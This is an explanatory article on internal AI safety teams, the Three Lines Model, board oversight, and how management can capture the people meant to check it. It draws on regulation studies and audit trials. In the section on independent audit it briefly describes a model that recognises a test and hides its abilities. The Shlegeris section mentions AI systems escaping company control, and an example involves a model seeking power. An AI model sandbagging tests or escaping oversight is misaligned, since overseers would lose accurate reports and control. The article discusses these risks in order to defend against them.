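# Internal AI safety teams and capture: do dedicated safety units make companies safer?

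## What is an internal safety team, and what does capture mean?

An internal safety team is any unit that a company employs to find, assess or reduce the harms its own products may cause. Banks have risk departments, and operators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have safety departments. At AI companies, the harms include fraud by users, models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and models acting against their developers' wishes. Working inside the company gives the team access few outsiders have, but the company also pays their salaries, which gives management power over them. Internal capture means that the team comes to serve the managers it should check, as critics fear it will. Some critics add that companies point to their safety teams to persuade governments that outside rules are unnecessary.

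### The units and what they may decide

The phrase "safety team" covers units with quite different work. A large AI company may have all of the following, or only some.

| Unit | Its work | What it sees | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Develops methods to make models follow human intentions | Models in training, often early | Technical methods |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Measures whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | Test results before release | What to report to those who decide |
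| Product policy and abuse prevention | Writes usage rules and watches for violations | What people do with released products | Action against users who break the rules |
| Chief risk officer | Manages risk across the whole company | Reports from every department | Risk policy; a block on a release only if the company grants that power |
| Internal audit | Checks whether risk management works | In principle, any person, record or dataset it needs | What to examine and what to tell the board |
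| Board safety committee | Oversees the executives | Whatever executives, auditors and outside experts bring to it | Whatever the board has delegated to it |

OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, says its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violations, and pass what they learn to the safety teams further upstream. Another team, Preparedness, tests for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot always tell whether such a unit still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

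When a test goes badly, it matters whether the testers can only advise or also have stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a release or training run. A company usually sets this out in its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at a "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews those safeguards and may recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that this committee would become an independent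 oversight body of the board.

The framework therefore firmly prohibits releasing a model without adequate safeguards, but the executives who judge whether the safeguards are adequate are also responsible for the company's growth. Advice still has some influence, because an executive who overrules a written recommendation leaves a record that the board can read. A veto is also limited, because whoever appoints its holder can usually replace them.

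### One release, three lines

Many industries divide these jobs according to the Three Lines Model. The standard version, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), separates people who run the business and are responsible for managing its risks, people who support and challenge them, and people who independently check both groups. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out what each role would mean at an AI company.

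Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and wants to release it in six weeks. The research lead and the product manager form the first line. They build the model and own its risks, so they must either train it to refuse requests for attacks or limit access to vetted customers. They remain accountable if the model later helps a criminal, even if another department works on safety.

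The second line is the risk team, led by the chief risk officer. It supplies expertise that the builders lack, drafts the testing procedure, and then challenges what the builders report. For example, it might ask whether anyone tried the model with the tools a real attacker would use, or whether the product manager has assumed that customers will keep their passwords safe.

Internal audit, the third line, mainly examines the testing process. An auditor would check who chose the tests, whether the people who ran them had also built the model, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results. Internal audit need not test the model again, although it may commission outsiders to attack it. It reports its findings to the board as well as to management.

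The lines describe roles, and the IIA allows one team to hold both first-line and second-line roles. A safety researcher who trains the model to refuse dangerous requests is doing first-line work, whatever the department is called, but does second-line work when reviewing a colleague's safeguards. Schuett thought that AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because these teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility. According to the IIA, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", even when they report directly to the board, which limits what any reorganisation can achieve. Only the third line is defined by its independence, which it keeps by making no management decisions and by declining to vouch for work it recently ran.

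The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* follows the same scheme but calls the roles ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with the board overseeing all three. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is stricter than the IIA about combining ownership with support and monitoring. The code presumes that a large company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, OpenAI reportedly planned to replace its departing head of safety with a single executive in charge of both research and safety teams. The code discourages this kind of merger, but that alone does not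 put the company in breach, since another executive could hold the monitoring role.

### What a board can know

A board of directors has a legal duty to oversee a company's risks and can dismiss the chief executive, but it knows far less than the chief executive does. Directors from outside the company work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the board) depends on an agent (the executives) who knows more and may want something different. In the example above, the directors might receive two pages stating that the model passed its tests, without learning that the testers had four days or that someone dropped the hardest test.

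The Three Lines Model's remedy is a second channel to the board. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board can trust that account. The second channel adds new information only if the auditor's reporting line leads to the board. A team's reporting line is the people it answers to, who set its budget, pay and careers. The IIA therefore wants the board to hire and fire the head of audit, approve and fund the audit plan, and hold sessions with no managers present. Even so, Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors.

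Schuett takes OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a cautionary example. The directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. They then had to resign after internal criticism and a public outcry. The episode shows that directors' belief that they are missing information can have serious consequences. Many of the details were not public when Schuett wrote, and he does not argue that an audit function would have changed the result.

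### Capture of regulators and capture of teams

The word "capture" comes from the study of government. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" rather than the public's. He reasoned that a few firms each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while the cost spreads over millions of voters who have little reason to study it. Firms often want protection from new competitors more than a cash subsidy, which they would have to share with every newcomer. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator of the time, which had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

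Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. His statistics also gave his thesis only weak support. He found that American states with longer railway hauls, where trucks competed less with trains, allowed heavier trucks, and he took this as a sign of railway influence. But those states may have allowed heavier trucks because they were thinly populated, so the trucks endangered fewer people.

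Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a higher standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from the regulation but less than it should, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime.

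These demands also apply to a company's safety team. To make a convincing case for internal capture, a critic would have to specify what the team ought to be doing, show that its findings or decisions had shifted towards what management wanted, and trace the shift to something management did. Intent matters less inside a company, since pay and promotion can bias people's judgement without anyone planning it. By this standard, the reported changes at OpenAI are grounds for suspicion but not proof. A new reporting line is an act of management, but it does not show that any finding changed as a result. A team is also not captured merely because it lost an argument or agreed with management that a safe product was safe.

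Whether companies use their safety teams to weaken or shape outside regulation is a separate question. An honest and independent team may still be its employer's best argument against a new law, even if none of its members want that. Schuett, who favours both the Three Lines Model and regulation, says one possible benefit of the model is that it could help companies avoid overly burdensome regulatory measures.

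The tactic has an old precedent, though it involved a public body. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it could shield the railways from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss, who quote the letter, caution that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and does not prove that the commission behaved as he expected.

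Companies can also influence rules without capturing them. Developers, civil society groups and independent experts all commented on drafts of the European code, and people who test models every day may know things that officials need. OpenAI (2026) has since published a governance framework to show how its practices align with that code and with Californian law, and describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The law may have raised company standards, or existing company practice may have determined what the law requires. To tell which, we would need to know what the rules would have required without the companies' influence.

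### Activity and outcome

Both disputes would be easier to settle if anyone could measure how much harm a safety team prevents. Companies mostly measure safety activity instead. Schuett lists the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the percentage of staff trained as typical indicators for a second-line team. Headcount and published reports also measure activity. A safety outcome is harm that did or did not occur, or a measured change in risk, and the indicators can rise or fall as safety improves. For example, a team may identify more risks because it is looking harder or because the product has become more dangerous.

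Research on the Three Lines Model has the same gap. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model helps organisations control their risks, although in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those familiar with it said their organisation followed it. The evidence on internal audit alone is somewhat better. One study surveyed the heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But perceived risk can fall without any change in actual risk, which would be false reassurance, meaning more confidence in a safety team than its protection justifies.

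It is hard to judge from a company's record whether its safety team prevents catastrophes, partly because catastrophes are rare. Suppose that each release of a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a good safety team halves it. After twenty releases, a company without the team has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, and a company with the team has a 90 per cent chance. A clean record over twenty releases is therefore almost no evidence of a good team. It would take about 320 releases in a row without a disaster before that record was five times as likely with the team as without it. Meanwhile, the delay that the team caused shows up in the next quarter's revenue, but nobody can point to the disaster that the delay may have averted.

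Near misses offer a partial solution to this problem. The European code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not, and it asks companies that report a serious incident to include any related data on near misses. Test findings can help in a similar way. If testers discover that a model will carry out a working attack, and engineers remove the behaviour before release, repeating the test can measure the improvement and the company can credit the people responsible. But this measurement covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for.

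## How can a team inside a company make its products safer?

A safety team prevents harm only when its work leads someone to build, change or hold back a product. Supporters argue that insiders can make this happen more often than outsiders because they see more, see it sooner and know the technology better. They also expect a separate team to report more honestly than the people who built the product and want to release it. Much of the case rests on reasoning and on practice in other industries, because AI companies have barely tried some of the arrangements supporters recommend.

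### Access and timing

Companies mostly hire outsiders to answer narrow technical questions. For example, the research organisation METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research tests them for deception. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks cover how a company runs itself, including whether it follows its own safety framework. These checks also largely miss the period when employees use a new model before its release, when someone could already steal or misuse it.

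An internal team can, at least in principle, read the logs, ask an engineer why a test took three attempts, and notice when a planned test disappears from the schedule. It can also keep records as events happen. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warns that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, it may already have lost or overwritten the information that would explain the cause.

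The drawback is that employees usually need permission to publish their findings, though outsiders may not be much freer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

Early access also leaves more ways to fix a problem. The model in the earlier example is unusually good at finding security flaws. If the safety team warns engineers of the danger before training, they might leave collections of attack code out of the training data. Six weeks before release, they can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who can use it. But filters and refusals let some harmful requests through, as Gomez and colleagues point out, and they offer no protection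 if someone steals the model.

The European code therefore asks companies to run lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points they might define by time, computing power or stage of training. This favours people already inside the company. Gomez and colleagues warn that a full audit may not be feasible while developers are changing a model rapidly, and major releases arrive roughly every 110 days. Early tests do not replace later ones, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training and people sometimes discover them long after release.

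### Skill

Finding out what a model can do takes skill. A tester who only asks for a working cyberattack may get a refusal or a clumsy attempt, and conclude that the model is harmless. A determined attacker would go further, perhaps by training the model on examples of the task or connecting it to other software. Testers have to make a similar effort to draw out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation.

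Companies differ greatly in how well they explain this part of their testing. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for describing several elicitation methods in detail, but gave five of the 12 companies zero because nothing in their frameworks suggested the companies knew that testers need to match what attackers would do. These scores are for published documents, and a company's actual testing may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

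A permanent team can build up this skill from one release to the next. The engineers who trained a model may still know its weaknesses better than anyone on the safety team, but they also want to release it, which is the main reason not to leave the testing to them.

### Independence from the people who want the release

In the article on internal audit, Schuett describes several ways a developer's tests can mislead and suggests what an independent auditor could do about each.

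Sometimes a developer never tests for a particular ability. An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests and ask an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the real world. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from an initial set, which would help decision-makers judge how much to trust the tests.

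Testing can also be biased, because the people who test a model during training are often the people who build it, and they have strong incentives to finish quickly. They may play down a worrying result without realising it. An auditor could sit in on their discussions and challenge convenient interpretations.

Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that could recognise a test and hide its abilities would pass. Auditors with enough technical knowledge could look for this deception themselves. Schuett compares this to the work of a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that tries to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail.

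Only the problem of bias clearly calls for someone independent, because a testing team could not easily judge its own excuses. A good team could widen its own list of tests, or study how well those tests predict behaviour, while still reporting to the head of research.

The same bias can affect whether a company keeps its promises. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their safety frameworks to pause development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They might comply only superficially, for example by holding the required review after the company has told customers the launch date, when everyone present would know which answer was welcome. The paperwork would show no problem, so Schuett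 wants auditors to attend meetings and interview staff as well as review documents.

### Informing the board and hearing from staff

People in corporate governance often call internal audit the board's "eyes and ears", because auditors tell directors how far to trust what executives report. Schuett imagines a board that trusts the company's safety framework without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. An auditor could discover this by comparing the framework with what staff do.

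Better information matters most where directors can act on it. OpenAI's framework allows the board to reverse management's decisions, so an accurate warning could in principle stop a release. But directors can also receive too many reports. If auditors, risk managers and outside testers use different terms and thresholds, the board may struggle to combine their findings, a problem known as assurance fatigue. Schuett recommends a shared vocabulary and, where appropriate, a single integrated report.

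Some of the most important information may come from employees who are afraid to share it. In Schuett's example, an engineer is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Telling a journalist could expose dangerous technical details, and telling the engineer's manager is pointless. An internal auditor who does not report to that manager could hear the concern in confidence, take it to the board and advise the engineer on protection. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal audit.

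Staff also need a way to bypass the contact point, in case their complaint is about the person who runs it. Anthropic's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, lets staff report breaches anonymously to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises a route to the board for reports about that officer's conduct. Staff may not use these routes even when they exist. The European code suggests using anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and looking at whether the company acts on the reports it receives.

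How well an internal audit team works depends on its staff. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so Schuett expects companies to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

### From detection to decision

These advantages help at different points. Access and skill help a team find flaws, while a route to the board helps its warnings reach someone who can act. That person must then be willing to act, unless the team can use its own stop authority. A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much the later steps matter.

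Suppose that a company's products contain 100 serious flaws over several years. The safety team detects 60 of them. Half of its warnings reach the person who decides on the release, which leaves 30, and half of those change the decision. The team has therefore stopped 15 flaws, or 15 per cent:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15

The company releases the other 85. Nobody had found 40 of these, but somebody on the safety team knew about the remaining 45.

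| Change to the company | Flaws detected | Warnings that reach the decision-maker | Of those, warnings that change the decision | Serious flaws stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Better detection | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Better route to the decision-maker | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Better route and more authority | 60% | 90% | 90% | about 49% |
| All of these | 90% | 90% | 90% | about 73% |

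Hiring better testers raises the share of flaws stopped from 15 to 22.5 per cent. Improving one of the two later steps instead raises it to 27 per cent, and improving both raises it to about 49 per cent. The later steps have more room for improvement because they start lower. In a company where managers already act on nearly every warning, better testers would be the obvious investment.

Skill and authority also make each other more valuable. Better detection adds only 7.5 percentage points when most warnings lead to no change, but about 24 points when the other two steps work well. A company that hires excellent researchers and gives them no influence wastes much of what it pays for. Even a team with a perfect veto cannot use it on the 40 flaws it never finds.

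The calculation treats the three steps as separate. In practice, managers are more likely to listen to a tester who can demonstrate a working attack than to one who only suspects that an attack is possible, so skill can improve all three steps. But good testers may leave if managers keep ignoring them. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which would delay safe products if managers acted on every warning. And it doesn't count the team's benefit when engineers fix flaws in advance because they expect someone to check.

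Managers sometimes have selfish reasons to listen when a safety team asks them to delay a release. Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion, or 9 per cent, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, and Schuett cites this to argue that a delay can be in a developer's own interest. But investors could see those mistakes immediately. Managers have much less reason to delay if a flaw would harm strangers a year later and nobody could trace it to the company.

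### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Redwood, imagines a company in a great hurry. It talks about the risks of AI but does not take seriously misalignment, the danger that models will act against their developers' wishes. Ten employees do take it seriously. They have little political capital, and their best hope is to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

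Shlegeris thinks these ten could still reduce the risk substantially. They could gather concrete evidence of danger, install safeguards that make it harder for an AI system to escape the company's control, and do research towards models that people could trust with more responsibility. Their safeguards would have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes pictures the team having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The safeguards would also have to require very little work from colleagues, who would undo any measure that made their own jobs harder. The team could use complicated methods as long as it handled the complications itself. Sympathetic researchers elsewhere, who would far outnumber the ten, could help by developing ready-to-use methods.

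These employees mostly avoid the two weak steps in the calculation above, because they do not need to persuade an executive if they can fix the problem themselves. Shlegeris concludes that having ten such employees is much better than having none.

A commenter on the essay, whom others address as Rohin and who draws on experience at Google, objects that almost everything useful affects other people's work. Large software systems are so complicated that even finding out how one works means interrupting busy colleagues. In companies with more than a thousand people, information flows badly unless someone works to improve it. If this is right, the ten need cooperation for nearly everything, and the weak steps return. Rohin also thinks 3 per cent of the computing power is far too much to expect and suggests about 0.3 per cent, but believes the team could do useful safety work even with that.

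Rohin allows one promising exception. The team could monitor how employees use AI models inside the company by checking the records afterwards, so nobody has to wait for approval. It could combine this with analysis the company wants anyway. Another commenter suggests safeguards that improve the product, for example by catching users who trick a model into breaking its rules. Both opportunities are real but much narrower than the original argument suggests, and they would not help much if the dangerous decision were to release the model at all.

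The two sides are arguing about an imaginary company, and neither offers a case in which such a group succeeded or failed. They agree more than they seem to, since one reply includes the caveat that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill, so ten randomly chosen safety researchers might achieve little. Comparing ten people with none also leaves out what they could do elsewhere. The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* similarly concludes that some jobs at these companies could do a lot to reduce risk, while others could do substantial harm.

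### What experts recommended in 2023

Specialists in AI safety and governance broadly supported giving internal safety teams a more formal place in the company. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts in April and May 2023 which practices companies should adopt if they aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and 51 replied. About half of the respondents worked at such companies, and most of the others worked in universities or civil society.

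Of the 51 respondents, 44 (86.3 per cent) agreed that these companies should have an internal audit team, and only three disagreed. Fewer people answered the questions about the other two arrangements. A board risk committee was supported by 30 out of 37 (81.1 per cent), and a chief risk officer by 30 out of 38 (78.9 per cent).

This support was strong but not unusual, since an average of 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each of the survey's 50 proposals. Internal audit was about as popular as the average proposal, and the other two were slightly less popular. Third-party audits of models received 98 per cent. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording encouraged agreement, since it is easier to support an audit team in general than a particular team with a particular budget. They did not ask people to explain their answers. They also acknowledge that they probably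 favoured experts they already knew, and that future surveys should include more people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The survey measured opinion in a small field in 2023, before anyone could observe how these arrangements worked at AI companies.

Companies have been slow to write the three arrangements into their safety frameworks. By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues had given seven of 12 companies a zero for internal audit and eight a zero for an executive risk officer. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean company Naver received meaningful credit for board oversight of risk. Anthropic had the clearest equivalent of a chief risk officer, but its framework did not make clear whether that person decided on releases or challenged the people who did.

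A company that scores zero may still have the arrangement. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, but Amazon scored zero for it because its AI framework did not give its auditors a role. Companies that follow the voluntary European code now have to describe in their frameworks who is responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so later frameworks may describe these arrangements more fully.

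## How does management come to control the people meant to check it?

Management can capture an internal safety team without anyone ordering a false result. Managers decide what the team's staff earn, how much computing power they get, when they hear about a new product and whether their team will exist next year. Any of these decisions can change what the staff find or are willing to say, sometimes without the staff noticing.

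Most of the evidence comes from interviews with auditors and people who review AI products. Interviews can show how the pressure works, but not how common it is. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in India gives stronger evidence that what auditors report depends on who chooses and pays them.

### What responsible-AI staff told researchers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 with people who worked or had worked on "responsible AI" and four with other people in machine learning. Responsible-AI teams try to stop a company's products from treating groups of people unfairly, spreading misinformation or doing other harm. Their staff mostly found colleagues friendly but had little authority to require changes, so they had to persuade one product team after another.

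Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024, *Minimum Viable Ethics*) interviewed 26 people who did similar work at eight companies. They asked separately whether these staff had established lasting procedures and whether the procedures had changed any products. Many interviewees had built standard tests, review steps and shared tools. But when asked what product teams did with the results, they often admitted they did not really know.

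Both studies rely on what people remember and choose to tell. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure in their jobs. Product managers barely appear, though they might have said that the advice was poor or came with no practical solution. The two studies largely agree, but Ahlawat and colleagues borrowed part of their theory from the earlier one, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence. The interviews are also more than three years old, and few concerned tests for dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Teams that run those tests may have more power, since some safety frameworks now tie releases to the results.

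### Pay, promotion and shares

Technology companies often judge employees by a few main targets, such as revenue or the number of monthly users. Someone who delays a launch to fix a problem makes these targets harder to reach and may be penalized at the next promotion round. One of Ali's interviewees said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel products at the last minute and had no protection if they reacted badly. Boeing employees who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf faced similar pressure.

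The targets also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to slow a product down. A former intern at a company that made money from users' attention told Ali and colleagues that his team could slow the product down only by proving that the company would otherwise lose even more money. He never saw evidence that strong, and the product team did not have to prove that its product was harmless.

Company shares give safety staff a financial stake in whether a model is released. Suppose a tester owns shares worth $1 million, and a delay would lower the share price by 5 per cent, costing the tester $50,000. Releasing the model carries a 1 per cent chance of a scandal that would halve the price, an expected loss of $5,000. The tester is therefore $45,000 better off, on average, approving the release, however badly the scandal would hurt people outside the company. Shares still encourage staff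 to prevent failures that investors would punish.

People can respond to such incentives without being dishonest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* compares auditors with judges, doctors and teachers, whose own interests bias their judgement even when nobody accuses them of corruption.

### Budgets and information

Managers can weaken a test without forbidding it. Suppose the model from the earlier example carries out a forbidden cyberattack once in every 500 attempts. Testers with enough computing power for 1,000 attempts have an 86 per cent chance of seeing an attack. If management gives them only a tenth of that computing power, they can make 100 attempts, and their chance falls to 18 per cent. They will then probably see no attack and can truthfully report that they found none, without anyone having altered a result.

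Money was a constant worry in the interviews. When a company had set nothing aside for ethics work, some of Ali's interviewees asked product teams to pay for it from their project budgets, so the people under review would be funding the review. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees were laid off, either before the study began or after their interviews. One said that a team's work "can be wiped out overnight". Staff who know this have a reason to be selective about which decisions they challenge.

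Reviewers also need information from the people they review. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that product teams would not give testers access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use, so the only way to test it properly was to write programs that collected data from the product. Another said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. In some cases the information was lost rather than withheld, because the engineers who built a model had left and no one who remained understood all of it.

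Financial auditors have the same problem. Daoust and Malsch, in *When the client is a former auditor*, studied 36 former auditors who now worked as accountants at companies that auditors examine. They used their knowledge of how auditors think to influence the audit, for example by filtering the information auditors received and coaching the auditors. An AI company's safety researchers could do much the same after moving to a product team, because they would know which questions the testers ask and which they forget.

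### Late consultation and reorganisation

Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. By then, a serious objection meant missing the launch date, and reviewers could not insist on a delay without a manager's support. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), the manager in charge sometimes refused when staff asked for one. One scientist in Ahlawat's study, brought in three months before a major launch, summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This happened even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

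Reviewers who are consulted late can only raise objections that take a lot of work to address. This can earn them a reputation for obstruction, which gives the next team a reason to consult them even later. Interviewees in Ali's study had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily.

Reorganisation breaks the personal relationships that staff without formal authority depend on. One intern in Ali's study had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Technology companies reorganise often, and product teams suffer too, so frequent changes are not evidence that a company is targeting safety staff. But a product team still controls its product after its manager changes, while a reviewer whose influence came from knowing the old manager has to start again. Some AI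 companies have closed safety teams altogether.

### Choosing the reviewers

Management can also get the answer it wants by choosing the reviewers. If managers pick the members of a review group or decide which outside testers to rehire, reviewers learn that being lenient gets them invited back. Selection works even if no reviewer changes an opinion, because managers stop inviting the strict ones.

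Even without any selection by managers, reviewers may end up working with the wrong teams. The reviewers Ali and colleagues interviewed spent more time with product teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not. Ahlawat and colleagues likewise found that the people who opened their products to review often had a personal interest in ethics. The most careless teams may therefore receive the least scrutiny. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and problems rarely arose, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible-AI team. Of the six who answered, only one had heard of such a team.

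### Adopting management's outlook

Pay and budgets put pressure on staff who still disagree with management, but over time staff may stop disagreeing. For *Internal auditors' roles*, Roussy (2013) interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration who were formally meant to act as watchdogs. They saw their main job as serving the top manager and the organisation, and they put the top manager ahead of the audit committee. Roussy describes them as helping and protecting the top manager, including by acting as a shield and keeping secrets. The auditors still considered themselves independent, in a qualified sense that Roussy calls "grey independence".

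These auditors worked for public bodies, which have no share price or product launches, so staff can come to serve management even without commercial pressure. The study covers one Canadian province, and the auditors had a legitimate role as advisers as well as checkers. But a board cannot rely on an auditor who puts the chief executive first when the two conflict.

A board also cannot easily detect this from the auditor's reports. Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), in *Internal Audit*, interviewed heads of audit and experienced auditors about impression management, the techniques heads of audit use to present their work favourably in their yearly account to the audit committee.

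At AI companies, the change may begin as a tactic. One of Ali's interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product instead. Many of Ahlawat's interviewees did the same, or argued that a change would keep the company out of court. These arguments often worked, but they limited which problems staff could raise. A product manager on one ethics team said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it clearly hurt the product and skipping it carried no near-term legal risk. Staff sometimes dropped requests before making them because they expected management to refuse, which left no record of a disagreement.

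Some interviewees went further and said that product managers should make the final decision because they understood benefits and drawbacks for users that ethics staff did not. This may be a sensible division of responsibility, but a captured employee would say the same thing, so we can't tell from an interview which explanation is right.

### Signs of capture

A director, an auditor or a well-informed journalist might notice signs of each of these routes, but every sign could also have an innocent explanation.

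| Route | What an observer might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and promotion | People who objected to releases rise more slowly than people who approved them | The objectors did worse work |
| Company shares | People who judge a release own large stakes that they can soon sell | The company pays everyone partly in shares |
| Budget and computing power | Tests shrink after an unwelcome result | Testers found a cheaper method |
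| Control of information | Testers receive a different version of the model from the one customers get | Engineers were still changing the model |
| Late consultation | The company announces a launch date before the review starts | Engineers redesigned the product late |
| Reorganisation | A team gets a new boss soon after a dispute | Every department got a new boss |
| Choice of reviewers | Managers stop using the strictest reviewers | Those reviewers raised too many false alarms |
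| Management's outlook | The team raises fewer objections each year | The products became safer |

Several signs together are more convincing than one, especially if they follow a particular dispute. Even then, an observer would not know whether any finding had changed. The most direct way to find out is to have the team's measurements repeated by someone management did not choose, as researchers did in Gujarat.

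### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses an audit firm, pays it, and receives the report, which also goes to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams must renew their certification every two years, a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

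Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and, by lottery, placed 233 under new rules for two years while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
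- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

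Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne dust, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

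The table gives approximate figures for air and water pollutants together, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so a shift of work to more honest firms cannot explain the drop.

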